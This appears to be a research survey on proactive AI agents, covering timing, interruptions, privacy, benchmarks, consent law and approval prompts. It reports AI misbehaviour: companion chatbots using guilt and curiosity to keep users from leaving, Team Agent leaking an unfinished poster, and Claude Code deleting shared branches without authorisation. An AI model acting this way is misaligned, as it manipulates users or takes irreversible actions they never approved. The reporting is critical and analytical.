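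The assistant intervened unasked 398 times. Students used 53% of the interventions and ignored or overlooked 35%. Pu and colleagues counted the remaining 12% as disruptions, in which the student looked at the assistant's contribution, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or reversed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their sense of disruption at 1.6 with the reactive version, 3.8 with the visible proactive version and 4.6 with the other proactive version. The difference between the two proactive versions could be due to chance.

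In return, students needed only about 19 seconds to take in each of the proactive assistant's contributions, compared with 35 seconds when they had to ask for help. Several said they felt more efficient, but the students finished the programs no faster, so the only evidence that they were more efficient is their impressions and the shorter reading times. Half of the students came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it, and some worried that they no longer understood their own programs.

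About a third of the disruptions came while students were writing code they had already planned. Only 7% came during debugging, although debugging accounted for a quarter of all interactions. After running a program, students expected a response and had an error message to discuss. A pause in typing was a poor sign that a student wanted help, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard.

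Some of the burden also came from not knowing what the assistant would do next. One student recalled that it had asked which of them should write a line of code. The student offered, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line.

False alarms do not bother everyone. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes a system that follows practical tasks, such as preparing food, from the user's viewpoint and offers guidance at each step. In a study of 20 people, three noticed it speaking when it should have been silent, but found this acceptable because most of the messages were reminders that came a little early. Such a reminder is easy to recognise and takes a moment to ignore. A needless change to someone's code takes longer to deal with, because the programmer has to read it before deciding whether to undo it.

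### Team Agent at Google

In a group, one misplaced message can interrupt everybody. Suppose a message is worth 4 points to one member of a team and takes 1 point from each of nine others. The message does more harm than good, but an agent that considers only the person it is helping will send it.

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), Qadri, Denton and colleagues studied Team Agent, an agent of this kind, inside the company that built it. They all work at Google or Google DeepMind, and some of them developed the agent. Team Agent had its own account, with access to a team's chats, shared documents and bug list. People could call on it by name, but without being asked it also filed bugs that came up in conversation, scheduled meetings, wrote up ideas as documents and commented on how colleagues spoke to each other. It was instructed to be friendly and sociable. More than 20 teams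 used it over five months, producing over 41,000 conversational turns, more than 11,000 of them from the agent.

In June and July 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 Team Agent users from 11 teams. Most were software engineers, and the others were managers and research scientists. Some had used the agent for five months and others for a week. The researchers deliberately chose people with favourable and unfavourable opinions, so the interviews show what could happen when such an agent joined a team, but not how often it happened.

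People valued help with routine chores and with finding things in crowded chats. When a technical lead asked for a design document, Team Agent found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and that had been lost in the chat. The lead approved it. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent suggested that two people who were dominating the conversation move to a side thread, which one interviewee thought it handled nicely. It also found a software bug in a way that one user thought no human would have tried. Another user called it a "lifesaver".

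Team Agent's mistakes often came from taking information too literally. It treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it left a series of comments about contradictions between successive versions of the same document. Developers arrived the next morning to a pile of notifications and had to leave their work to read them. It also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports, although executives do not normally fix bugs.

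Other interventions broke the unwritten rules of conversation. When colleagues were having a lively debate in chat, the agent offered to arrange a meeting to resolve their disagreement. One interviewee pointed out that somebody then had to turn a colleague down for a meeting neither of them had wanted. The agent also reacted to messages with emoji, which in a team chat often signal that someone is dealing with a problem. One employee said that colleagues stopped answering requests for help because they saw the agent's reaction and assumed someone had taken charge.

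Team Agent also sent people private messages about their tone. It criticized a sarcastic joke that it had taken seriously, and one user felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints. Several people felt watched. Some moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent, and others created such chats just for privacy. One interviewee suspected that the team was using its main chat less, but Qadri and colleagues did not measure this. One manager, however, thought criticism from an agent might help when a senior person behaved badly and no colleague dared to say so.

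Several interviewees thought that an agent should earn its freedom to act, as a new employee does. One complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," and suggested letting an agent prove itself on requests before allowing it to contribute unasked. Some teams were already doing something similar. One gave Team Agent only low-stakes tasks inside its own chat, where people could easily correct mistakes. The comparison with a new employee is imperfect because, as another interviewee noted, an agent can be excellent at debugging and hopeless at social norms, a combination that is rare in people. Good work on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the agent is ready for another.

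How the agent was introduced also affected people's reactions to it. Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined, and an administrator could limit whom it messaged privately. Even so, one user could not remember anyone agreeing to private messages, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". People who saw the agent as their own team's experiment were more patient with its mistakes.

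Google has a commercial interest in such agents, but the researchers who conducted the interviews did not help build this one, the developers saw only the final insights and anonymised quotations, and the findings are unflattering to the product. A more serious limitation is that the evidence consists of the recollections of 17 people at one technology company, where employees are used to trying new AI tools.

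### Five weeks with an AI teammate

*Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 undergraduate teams (48 study participants) over five weekly sessions, which can show changes in opinion that single interviews cannot. In each session, the teams solved problems with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy and chatted for about ten minutes. The agent joined in when the software detected, for instance, that a group had agreed too quickly or that someone had gone quiet. In nine randomly chosen teams, it questioned the group's ideas. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions but did not comment on the task.

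Students found the encouraging agent less helpful in every session, and some described it as an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that worked with it came to rate their own collaboration more highly, starting below the other teams and ending above them. The agent may have gradually drawn quieter students in. The teams may also have bonded over their irritation with it, since those that found it least helpful improved the most. The study is too small to show which explanation is right, and a technical fault left only four of the five sessions usable.

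As at Google, students judged the agent largely by what it did. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict how helpful they found Alex Ivy, and their ratings varied with its contributions that week. At Google, praise and complaints mostly concerned particular interventions, though resentment at having the agent imposed affected some people's opinions from the start. A friendly manner did not make up for a lack of useful help in either study. Some Google employees disliked Team Agent's emojis and praise, while others found that its warmth made it easier to trust.

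The students rated Alex Ivy as more helpful in sessions when it wrote more, so fewer messages are not always better. But the software limited it to roughly 30% of the turns, and the students used it for a few minutes a week, whereas Team Agent was in its users' chats all day.

### Watching and revealing

An agent that only answers requests can look up what it needs when someone asks, but one that volunteers help has to read every email because it cannot know in advance which one will reveal a clash with a dentist's appointment. If one email in a hundred leads to a useful warning, the agent reads the other 99 without any benefit to the user. The user therefore loses privacy even when the agent stays silent, and limiting the number of messages it sends does not reduce that loss. The people who wrote those emails also lose some privacy, without having been asked.

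Deng, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents*, argue that a proactive agent needs competence, a sense of timing and "civility", meaning respect for people's personal and social boundaries. They compare an agent that has only competence to an overprotective parent who monitors everything. They also give the example of a shopping or film recommender that intrudes by asking for more and more personal details to improve its suggestions.

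An agent that volunteers help can also reveal information to the wrong people. A Google employee had left an unfinished poster in a shared team folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how it was going, the employee said that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show it to everyone. Team Agent immediately posted a link to the poster. The agent had access to the file and the link was relevant, but the employee had not wanted anyone to see the poster yet.

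The calendar assistant could make a similar mistake by telling the colleague that the woman has a dentist's appointment at three, which discloses something about her health, when it could just say she is busy then. If the assistant instead alerts the woman while she is sharing her screen in a meeting, everyone there can read the message.

Team Agent's developers tried to prevent leaks by stopping it from using its private conversations in group chats, but this made it less useful. One interviewee compared it with a good programme manager, who can hear something in confidence and act on it without repeating it. But Qadri and colleagues also heard from people who worried that the agent might repeat something from a chat of 20 people in one with 1,500. Rules for such cases are hard to write, because even the engineers sometimes misjudged what they could share. Until agents show better discretion,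 a designer who wants to prevent leaks has to keep their memories of different conversations separate and accept that they will miss some chances to help.

According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent collected and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat systems that employees already used, but it made them uneasy because it took part in their conversations. An agent that rarely spoke might read just as much and worry people less. Users' comfort is therefore a poor guide to how much of their information an agent has seen, and they need some way to check.

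### Messages that bring users back

Team Agent's worst interventions were attempts to help, but some messages mainly benefit the company that sends them. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about Meta's Omni project, which was training chatbots to write to people first on Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The chatbots were characters that users could create in Meta's AI Studio. In a sample message, a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" offered recommendations for the user's next movie night. Meta confirmed to TechCrunch that it was testing follow-up messages, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*.

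Under the limits in the documents, The Decoder reported, a chatbot could write first only if the user had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and it could then send only one follow-up. These rules would have stopped a character from sending a stream of unanswered messages. But someone can type five messages in a minute or two out of curiosity, without wanting to hear from the character again. The limit also seems to have applied to each chatbot separately, in which case a user who tried ten characters could receive ten follow-ups.

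Meta's stated reasons combined its users' interests with its own. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the aim to "provide value for users", while SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes an effort to bring users back and keep them. TechCentral.ie (2025) adds that the project was not designed as a remedy for loneliness. Supporters could reply that reminders help people who forget what a chatbot can do, an argument Siegler makes for proactive agents in general. Some people may also want a companion that sometimes writes first, as a friend would.

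The main difficulty with this defence is that companies tend to measure value by how much people use a product. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what such figures can conceal by studying how apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot respond when the user says goodbye. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so the companies behind them have a reason to delay the user's departure. A chatbot that answers a goodbye by opening a new topic is proactive in the broad sense, because the user has just indicated that she wants to stop.

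In three collections of real chatbot conversations, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell from the user, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest ones. A tactic aimed at farewells therefore reaches the most engaged users most often.

One study tested six popular companion apps by having the language model GPT-4o play the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"), and others aroused curiosity, for example by mentioning a selfie the chatbot had taken that day. The percentage may be different for people who have talked to the same companion for months, because these farewells came from a simulated user after short conversations.

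In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's subsequent activity by up to 14 times. The absolute increase could still be small if people normally write very little after a goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity and anger at the attempt to hold them back, rather than enjoyment. In the company's statistics, however, messages sent in protest look the same as messages from people enjoying the conversation.

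The tactics also carried risks for the companies. In the last experiment, they made people more likely to consider the app manipulative, intend to leave it, speak badly of it, and think the company legally liable. Needy or coercive replies did the most damage. A company that measures only minutes of use will notice the gain at once but may not connect it with the customers it loses later. Deng and colleagues similarly warn that if a chatbot steers conversations towards a product the seller chose without regard to users' preferences, users may conclude that profit comes before their needs and stop trusting the agent.

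### Rules on consent

Most laws on unsolicited messages predate conversational AI agents and concern marketing. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally requires companies to obtain consent before sending marketing by automated call, email or text message. A company may write to existing customers about similar products without asking for consent if every message lets them opt out. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is more permissive about email, allowing companies to send commercial messages without prior consent if recipients can opt out.

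American rules for phones are stricter but have gaps. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires consent for many calls that use automatic dialling equipment or an artificial voice. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the definition of automatic dialling equipment to devices that use a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts a particular user about a past conversation would usually fall outside that definition.

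Follow-ups from a companion chatbot fit these laws poorly. A message such as "How was your movie night?" sells nothing, and it may arrive inside an app rather than by email or text. A regulator could argue that a message counts as marketing if it is meant to bring someone back to a service that shows advertisements, but the laws do not settle this.

Newer laws deal with AI more directly. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A few more minutes of unwanted conversation might not count as significant harm. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to take precautions for users in crisis and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It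 does not require operators to get users' consent before a chatbot messages them first.

A phone's notification settings often give users more control than the law does. Apps on iPhones and recent Android phones need the user's permission to send notifications, but a single permission can cover very different messages. If a user allows notifications so that her agent can tell her about a cancelled flight, she may also receive invitations to chat. Developers can avoid this by asking permission for each kind of message separately and leaving invitations off by default.

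## Picking the moment to speak

A user who has agreed to hear about calendar clashes has not said when she wants to hear about them. The woman with the dentist's appointment spends Tuesday reading email, filling in a spreadsheet, talking on a call and chatting with colleagues, and her agent could mention Thursday's clash at any point. To choose one, it repeats five steps all day:

1. Divide the stream of screen, chat or sensor events into decision opportunities.
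2. At each one, estimate how much the user needs help and how badly an interruption would disturb her.
3. Speak, wait or drop the matter.
4. When speaking, choose a channel, such as a phone alert or a note on the screen.
5. Learn from her response.

Suppose she closes the spreadsheet and opens her calendar. The switch between programs is a decision opportunity. She needs to know about the clash before Thursday, and interruptions do less harm when someone has just finished a task, as she has. The agent therefore places a small note beside the budget meeting. If she opens the note, the agent has some evidence that this was a good moment, but ignoring it would be weaker evidence of a bad one, because she may not have seen it.

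### Dividing the stream

A designer can have an agent check whether to speak at fixed intervals or in response to events. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds by default. A large language model (LLM) reads the activity history at each of these 240 hourly checks, even if it then stays silent. An agent that checks only when something changes, such as when a person switches programs or pauses in a conversation, does less work. But it can miss a need that builds up without any event, as when someone stares at the same error message for ten minutes.

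Good moments to speak are rare. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated days in which the assistant checked for a suitable moment every two and a half minutes. Only 1.1% of the checks fell at one, or about four a day, so an agent that never spoke would be right at almost 99% of the checks.

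People's need for help also comes in bursts. In recordings of real computer use, people turned to AI chatbots several times in quick succession and then not for a long while. When a language model chose which of the same time points to seek help at, the bursts mostly disappeared. An agent that speaks at even intervals, such as once an hour, therefore fits real work poorly, and so does one trained only on simulated users.

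### Rules, small classifiers and language models

The trigger is the part of the system that decides, at each opportunity, whether to activate the agent. The simplest trigger is a fixed rule, such as offering help after 30 seconds without typing. It takes almost no computation, and users can understand it. But the same sign can mean opposite things. A user who stops typing may need help or may be busy thinking, as many of the programmers in Pu and colleagues' study were.

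Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared nine triggers on recorded desktop activity, including a rule, simple statistical models, text classifiers and three language models trained for the task. They measured how often a trigger rated a moment that required help above one that didn't, and how often it rated other moments above one that required silence. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect trigger scores 1.

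| Trigger | Recognising moments for help | Recognising moments for silence | Milliseconds per decision on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.585 | 0.496 | under 0.001 |
| Small language model answering yes or no | 0.668 | 0.504 | 162 |
| Larger language model answering yes or no | 0.644 | 0.597 | 1,157 |
| Small language model that drafts a suggestion first | 0.505 | 0.485 | 11,966 |
| Graph model | 0.738 | 0.639 | 14 |

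The graph model did best, and it is hundreds of times smaller than even the small language models, not counting a ready-made component that encodes text. It links each event to the files, programs, web pages and searches involved, and to the neighbouring events. If someone edits a script four times and searches for an error message in between, the graph connects all four edits to the same script, whereas a language model has to infer from a written log that they concern one file. The graph model then estimates the probability that the current event calls for help and scores each file or page for relevance. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system runs a language model, which writes a suggestion guided by the relevance scores.

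Adding this trigger to 14 language models raised their average F1 by 16.7 points, but little of that gain came from timing. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the models at every event and still supplied the relevant files, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the files with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points. Choosing what to talk about mattered more than choosing when, at least as measured by an automated judge's scores of the suggestions. The test probably understates the harm of bad timing, because it didn't involve people whose work could be interrupted.

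The experiment still shows that a trigger does not need a language model. A small trigger can watch a user's activity on her own laptop, although the activity history goes to the language model whenever the trigger fires. But its best scores are modest, and its probabilities were off by about 33 percentage points on average. A designer would have to correct these probabilities against real outcomes before using them in the expected-value formula.

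All three language models used as triggers in that comparison were small. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, given instructions but no special training, on more than 500 hours of real screen recordings, mostly from students. Software took a screenshot every second and started a new event whenever the person switched programs, which produced 28,528 events. About a quarter involved an AI chatbot. The researchers treated these as moments of need and mixed them with similar moments when the person had not turned to a chatbot. The models saw the five minutes before each moment and had to judge whether the person then turned to a chatbot.

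The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 64.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.9% because it predicted a need for help almost every time. It caught 96% of the real needs, but only 53% of its predictions of need were correct. Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects, and some began to make up problems the user might have later. Training helped more. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, rose from 57.3% to 74.0% after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62.1% after training on the same number of synthetic ones.

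These models are old by the standards of December 2026, and newer ones may score higher. The definition of need is a harder problem to fix. Opening a chatbot shows that someone wanted help, but she might have preferred to ask for it herself. In the recordings, a moment when she struggled on alone also counts as one when she needed no help.

### The PITCH benchmark

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PITCH, a benchmark built by asking people in group chats when they would have welcomed a message from an AI. The 89 participants held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. Each conversation lasted 15 to 25 minutes and was about either a research topic or plans for a trip or event.

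Afterwards, the participants reread their conversation and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, such as a price or an explanation of a term. They wrote 384 in all. For each message, every member of the group then marked an ideal turn (the contribution after which the message should come) and a window of acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all. This produced 1,091 judgments. Participants could change their minds after seeing the others' answers, but they kept 85% of the ideal turns they reconsidered.

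People agreed more often on a range of acceptable turns for a message than on a single ideal turn. A typical range covered six or seven turns. For 77% of the messages, at least one turn was acceptable to the whole group, but only 30% had an ideal turn that everyone chose. Some messages had two good moments. For example, participants placed one suggestion about snacks both when food first came up and much later, when the group returned to the subject.

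Wang, Yu and colleagues then gave the same messages to 15 language models, in 28 configurations, and asked where each message belonged. In the live test, a model saw one turn at a time and answered yes or no, and its first yes was final. In an easier version, it could also see the next five turns. In the easiest, it read the whole transcript before choosing.

| Who chose, and what they could see | On someone's ideal turn | Within someone's window |
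|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, live with the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, full transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice of turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models could recognise a good moment when they had the full transcript, but they spoke too soon when they had to decide live. Of their live placements, 46.4% came before anyone's window had opened, and only 1.0% came after every window had closed. On average, they spoke about a quarter of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the messages about halfway through. Letting the models see the next five turns helped little, because a typical early placement was 15 turns too early.

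The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 93% of cases, the only reason given for speaking was that the message was relevant. In 7% the reason was that the moment was right, and in 0.14% the model considered waiting. But a message can stay relevant for a whole conversation. If friends are planning a weekend away, hotel prices are relevant from the first message, but they are most useful once the group starts to discuss where to stay. A model that checks only for relevance will mention them long before then. It also has to estimate whether a better moment is likely to come, which is the value of waiting discussed earlier.

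Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself, because the first yes is final and small errors add up. If a model wrongly says yes at 3% of turns and the right moment is 26 turns away, it has a 55% chance of speaking too early. The lay people, who had not taken part in the conversations, faced the same constraint and were early 39.7% of the time. Their score of 23.7% is based on only 192 placements, so the margin of error is at least six points either way, and their lead over the average model could be chance. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, scored 32.8%. PITCH is therefore stronger evidence that live timing is hard than that people are better at it than models.

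The benchmark also holds the message fixed, whereas a real agent can reword a message to suit the moment. The participants judged with hindsight, and a real message might have changed the rest of the conversation. Each judgment concerned a single message, so PITCH doesn't measure how people would react to the fifth one in an hour. Only 4% of the judgments were that a message should never appear, because the participants wrote the messages to be useful. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can time a good message much more than whether it can withhold a bad one. The results may not apply to speech, because people can't skip a badly timed remark the way they can scroll past a text.

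One remedy would be to give the agent more choices than speaking or staying silent. For example, it could hold the hotel prices until somebody mentions where to stay, and delete them if the group books a room first. Wang, Yu and colleagues conclude that agents should weigh speaking now against waiting, but they did not test an agent designed to do so.

### Learning from each user's reactions

The participants in PITCH often disagreed about the same message in the same conversation. An agent can allow for this by starting with a common threshold and adjusting it for each person.

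Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, tested a simple way to do this with 32 people who answered general knowledge questions on a computer. The system tracked their mouse movements and measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with mental strain. When the estimated strain passed a threshold, the program offered to explain part of the question. After each question, it adjusted the threshold by these rules:

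| Was help offered? | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No | +1 | −4 |
| Yes, and accepted | −1 | −2 |
| Yes, and not accepted | +4 | +2 |

The higher the threshold, the less often the agent offers help. The threshold rises most when a participant refuses help and then answers correctly, and falls most when a participant fails without having been offered help. Each participant answered 20 questions under these rules, 20 with the adjustments reversed and 20 with random adjustments. They got 62% right under these rules, compared with 51% under the reversed adjustments and 55% under the random ones. They accepted 68% of the offers, compared with 39% and 44% respectively.

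Better timing may not explain the whole improvement. Under the proper rules, people received about 14 offers in 20 questions, compared with about 11 in the other conditions. That difference could be due to chance, but people accepted about three more offers, so some of the benefit may have come from getting more help. The rules also depend on knowing whether the user answered correctly. A quiz program can check this immediately, but a calendar assistant may never get feedback on whether the woman regretted missing a meeting.

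Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead count the occasions on which a message was or wasn't welcome. Their system keeps separate counts for each half-hour of the day and for how long the user has been doing her current activity, because an offer that helps at the start of a task may be a nuisance once she is absorbed in it. It estimates the probability that a message is welcome as

(times welcome + 2.5 × overall rate) ÷ (times observed + 2.5)

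where the overall rate is the share of all moments at which this user welcomes a message. Suppose that the rate is 0.01, but she welcomed a message on three of the four occasions when she had just sat down to lunch. The estimate is 3.025 ÷ 6.5, or 0.47, well below the raw share of 0.75, because four occasions are little evidence. After 30 welcome messages in 40, it would be 0.71. The system makes a second estimate from similar activities at other times, gives both more weight when they rest on more observations, and speaks if the combined score passes a threshold. It adjusts that threshold by replaying recent decisions to see which setting would have worked best.

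In a simulation of 32 users over two weeks, the counting method reached an F1 of 30.5, compared with 10.7 for the best alternative, in which a language model wrote notes on its own mistakes. The counting method took about 2 milliseconds to decide to stay silent, compared with 688. It needed a few days to learn, recognising about 6% of the good moments in the first three days and 53% in the second week. Even then, it would have sent roughly seven badly timed messages and two well-timed ones a day.

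Real users would be harder to learn from than the simulated ones, who gave feedback after every check, even when the assistant stayed silent. A language model had also set the suitable moments in advance, partly by fixing a number of messages for each hour, which may favour a method that counts by time of day. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues discarded a random half of the feedback, F1 fell only to 25.6, but it fell to 13.4 when they kept just a quarter. Real feedback does not go missing at random, however, because users rarely comment on a message they never received. An agent can recover some of this information by watching what happens next, as LookOut did. If the woman fixes the clash herself ten minutes after the agent stayed silent, the agent probably missed a good moment to speak.

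### Timing away from the screen

An agent in smart glasses can help at a bus stop or in a shop, but running the camera all the time drains the battery, and the wearer glances at thousands of things a day that she doesn't want to discuss. The system in *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu et al., 2025) addresses both problems. The phone's motion and location sensors stay on, while the camera normally takes a picture once a minute. When the user is moving or near a place such as a shop or a station, the camera takes one every five seconds. A language model that also reads images then judges whether she needs help. If she doesn't, the camera slows down again.

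Before speaking, ProAgent also compares successive camera images to see whether the user is looking steadily at something or just walking past, and it blocks messages that closely resemble recent ones. It learns from spoken complaints and remembers where the user made them. If she says she doesn't care about bus times at a particular stop, it no longer announces them there but may still do so elsewhere.

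For ProAgent's evaluation, twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life, using smart glasses or a chest camera and a phone. They then watched their recordings and marked the periods when they would have accepted help, which lasted 2.8 minutes on average. ProAgent took about 4.5 seconds to respond, so speed was seldom a problem. Its timing was up to 27.7% more accurate than that of five comparison systems, with up to 20.5% fewer false alarms. Removing its final checks would have almost doubled the number of messages shown but barely changed its F1, so a designer who looked only at F1 could have missed the benefit of the checks.

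The same people later rated messages that ProAgent had generated from the recordings. More than 85% thought the timing was appropriate, and 75% did not find the messages intrusive. They preferred concrete facts, such as a train's arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help. Several wanted price comparisons for expensive goods but not for everyday shopping. These ratings are encouraging, but the participants judged the messages after the event, and they may feel differently about a reminder that appears in their glasses while they are crossing a road.

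### Quieter channels

An agent that is unsure whether to speak now can use a less disruptive channel. Suppose a message is worth 4 points to the user if she wants it now, but only 2 by the evening. An alert takes 2 points of her attention whether or not she wants the message, and a line in an evening digest takes 0.2. If *p* is the probability that she wants it, the expected value of the alert is 4*p* − 2 and that of the digest line is 2*p* − 0.2. The line is worth including when *p* is above 0.10, but the alert is better only when *p* is above 0.90. Between those values, an agent that can only send alerts must either interrupt her or stay silent. If the message is about a train that leaves in ten minutes, however, it is worthless by the evening, and the agent should send the alert whenever *p* is above 0.50.

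A daily digest suits news that can wait a few hours, such as a price drop or a summary of a long discussion. Claude Duet's morning brief is one example. A digest arrives when the user expects it, but it soon becomes too long to read if it includes everything the agent was unsure about. Giving each item an expiry date helps, as does deleting items the user has already dealt with.

An agent can let the user choose the moment by leaving a draft for her to find. For example, it can write a reply proposing four o'clock and leave it under a colleague's email without an alert, so she sees it when she opens the email to answer. The agent should check her calendar again at that point, because the draft may be hours old and four o'clock may no longer be free. People differ in how willing they are to accept work that an agent prepared while they were away.

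A visual marker, such as a coloured dot beside a calendar entry, shows that the agent has something to say without saying it. The user can easily ignore the marker, but she can also overlook it, so it is a poor choice for anything urgent. In group chats, an agent can attach a late contribution to the earlier message it concerns. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest this so that an agent can wait a few more turns before committing itself.

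The glasses or headset can also choose how to communicate to suit the situation. *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025) describes a Google prototype that uses a camera and microphone to work out what the wearer is doing and how noisy the place is. In a loud restaurant, it can show an icon instead of speaking, and if the wearer's hands are busy cooking, she can nod to accept a suggestion. Ten people tried it in 12 staged or filmed scenes and compared it with a voice assistant that waited for requests. They rated its mental demand at 21 out of 100, compared with 65 for the voice assistant, and most preferred it. But each exchange took 28.5 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the voice assistant, because the prototype made a suggestion and then waited for confirmation. The scenes also gave people an obvious reason to want help, so the test shows little about how they would react to suggestions they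 didn't need.

During a conversation, even an icon may draw someone's eyes away from the other person. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that whispers one to three words through an open-ear headset. A small language model detects silences and predicts whether the wearer needs help. If it predicts that they do, a larger model either writes the words or gives no response. In 100 recorded mock job interviews, the small model triggered the larger one 222 times, and the larger one gave help 101 times. Without a record of the help already given, the small model triggered the larger one 530 times, often repeating earlier triggers.

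Chen and colleagues tested the assistant on 15 people, who studied a text for a few minutes and then answered questions about it in conversation.

| | No help | Whispered help | Looking it up with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37% | 87% | 89% |
| Seconds before answering | 3.3 | 4.9 | 13.4 |
| Disruption to the conversation (1 to 5) | not rated | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Whispered help was almost as useful as looking up the answer and much less disruptive. Most of the delay with GPT-4o seems to have come from having to ask. Five people also asked it their questions aloud and heard equally short answers through the headset, but still took 11.7 seconds to reply. A whisper works well for a forgotten name or date, but few calendar clashes can be explained in three words. Only the wearers rated the disruption, and the people they were talking to may have felt differently about a partner who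 was listening to another voice.

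## Deciding where the agent must stop and ask the user during a task

An agent may have to stop partway through a task. Suppose the woman with the dentist's appointment tells her agent to "sort out Thursday". If the agent works out that the budget meeting should move to four o'clock but lacks permission to write to her colleagues, it should show her an approval prompt. If it has permission to write to anyone but doesn't know which of the two appointments she would rather keep, it should ask her.

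Asking for permission can't replace asking about preferences, or vice versa. If a user taps "Allow" on a prompt to send an email, she has authorised the message, but the agent still doesn't know whether she would have preferred to move her dentist appointment. If she answers "keep the dentist", the agent knows her preference but doesn't have her permission to write to eight people on her behalf. As language models get better at guessing people's wishes, they should need to ask fewer questions about preferences, but they will still need permission.

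A vague instruction can lead an agent to misread what the user wants and take an irreversible action without authorisation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example based on a real mistake by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same program). The agent looked for branches on the shared server whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and had not authorised an irreversible deletion.

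### Sorting actions by risk

Whether an action needs approval depends on how easily someone can reverse it, how much harm a mistake would do, whether it affects other people, and whether the user asked for it.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company applied the first two criteria to Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. In a test of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medicine that carried the wrong date. An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Anyone can correct a reminder in seconds, but someone who relies on it may discover the mistake only after missing a dose.

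*From Interaction to Impact* (2024) classifies the possible effects of an agent's actions on a phone, including effects on other people and effects that appear only later. These are easy to overlook because the person who answers the approval prompt may not be the one who suffers from a mistake.

The fourth criterion is stricter than it sounds, because a user often asks for a result without choosing the means. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an agent that helps a company manage its expenses and notices that the company spends too much on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the running job with the most similar name, which may not have been the one the user meant.

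The table applies these criteria to a personal assistant.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What a mistake could do | Who else it affects | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | There is no change to undo | Little, if the agent keeps the information to itself | People named in the entries | Go ahead once the user has connected the calendar |
| Draft an email | Yes, by deleting it | Waste a minute | Nobody | Go ahead |
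| Send the email | Rarely | Anything from embarrassment to a leaked secret | The recipients | Ask, unless the user specified the recipients and the content |
| Delete old messages | Only while they are in the bin | Lose something that nobody can replace | Perhaps people who share the account | Move them to the bin, and ask before emptying it |
| Pay for something | Sometimes, through a refund | Lose up to the whole sum | Anyone who shares the money | Ask, showing the seller and the total, unless the user has set a limit |

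These defaults are only starting points, because the same tool can send messages that need different amounts of care. A message saying "running five minutes late" needs less than one to the whole company. A designer can make an action less risky by splitting it into steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, recycle bins and trial runs that change nothing. An agent that drafts an email first can do nearly all of the work before it stops to ask, and the user can judge the finished email instead of a description of it.

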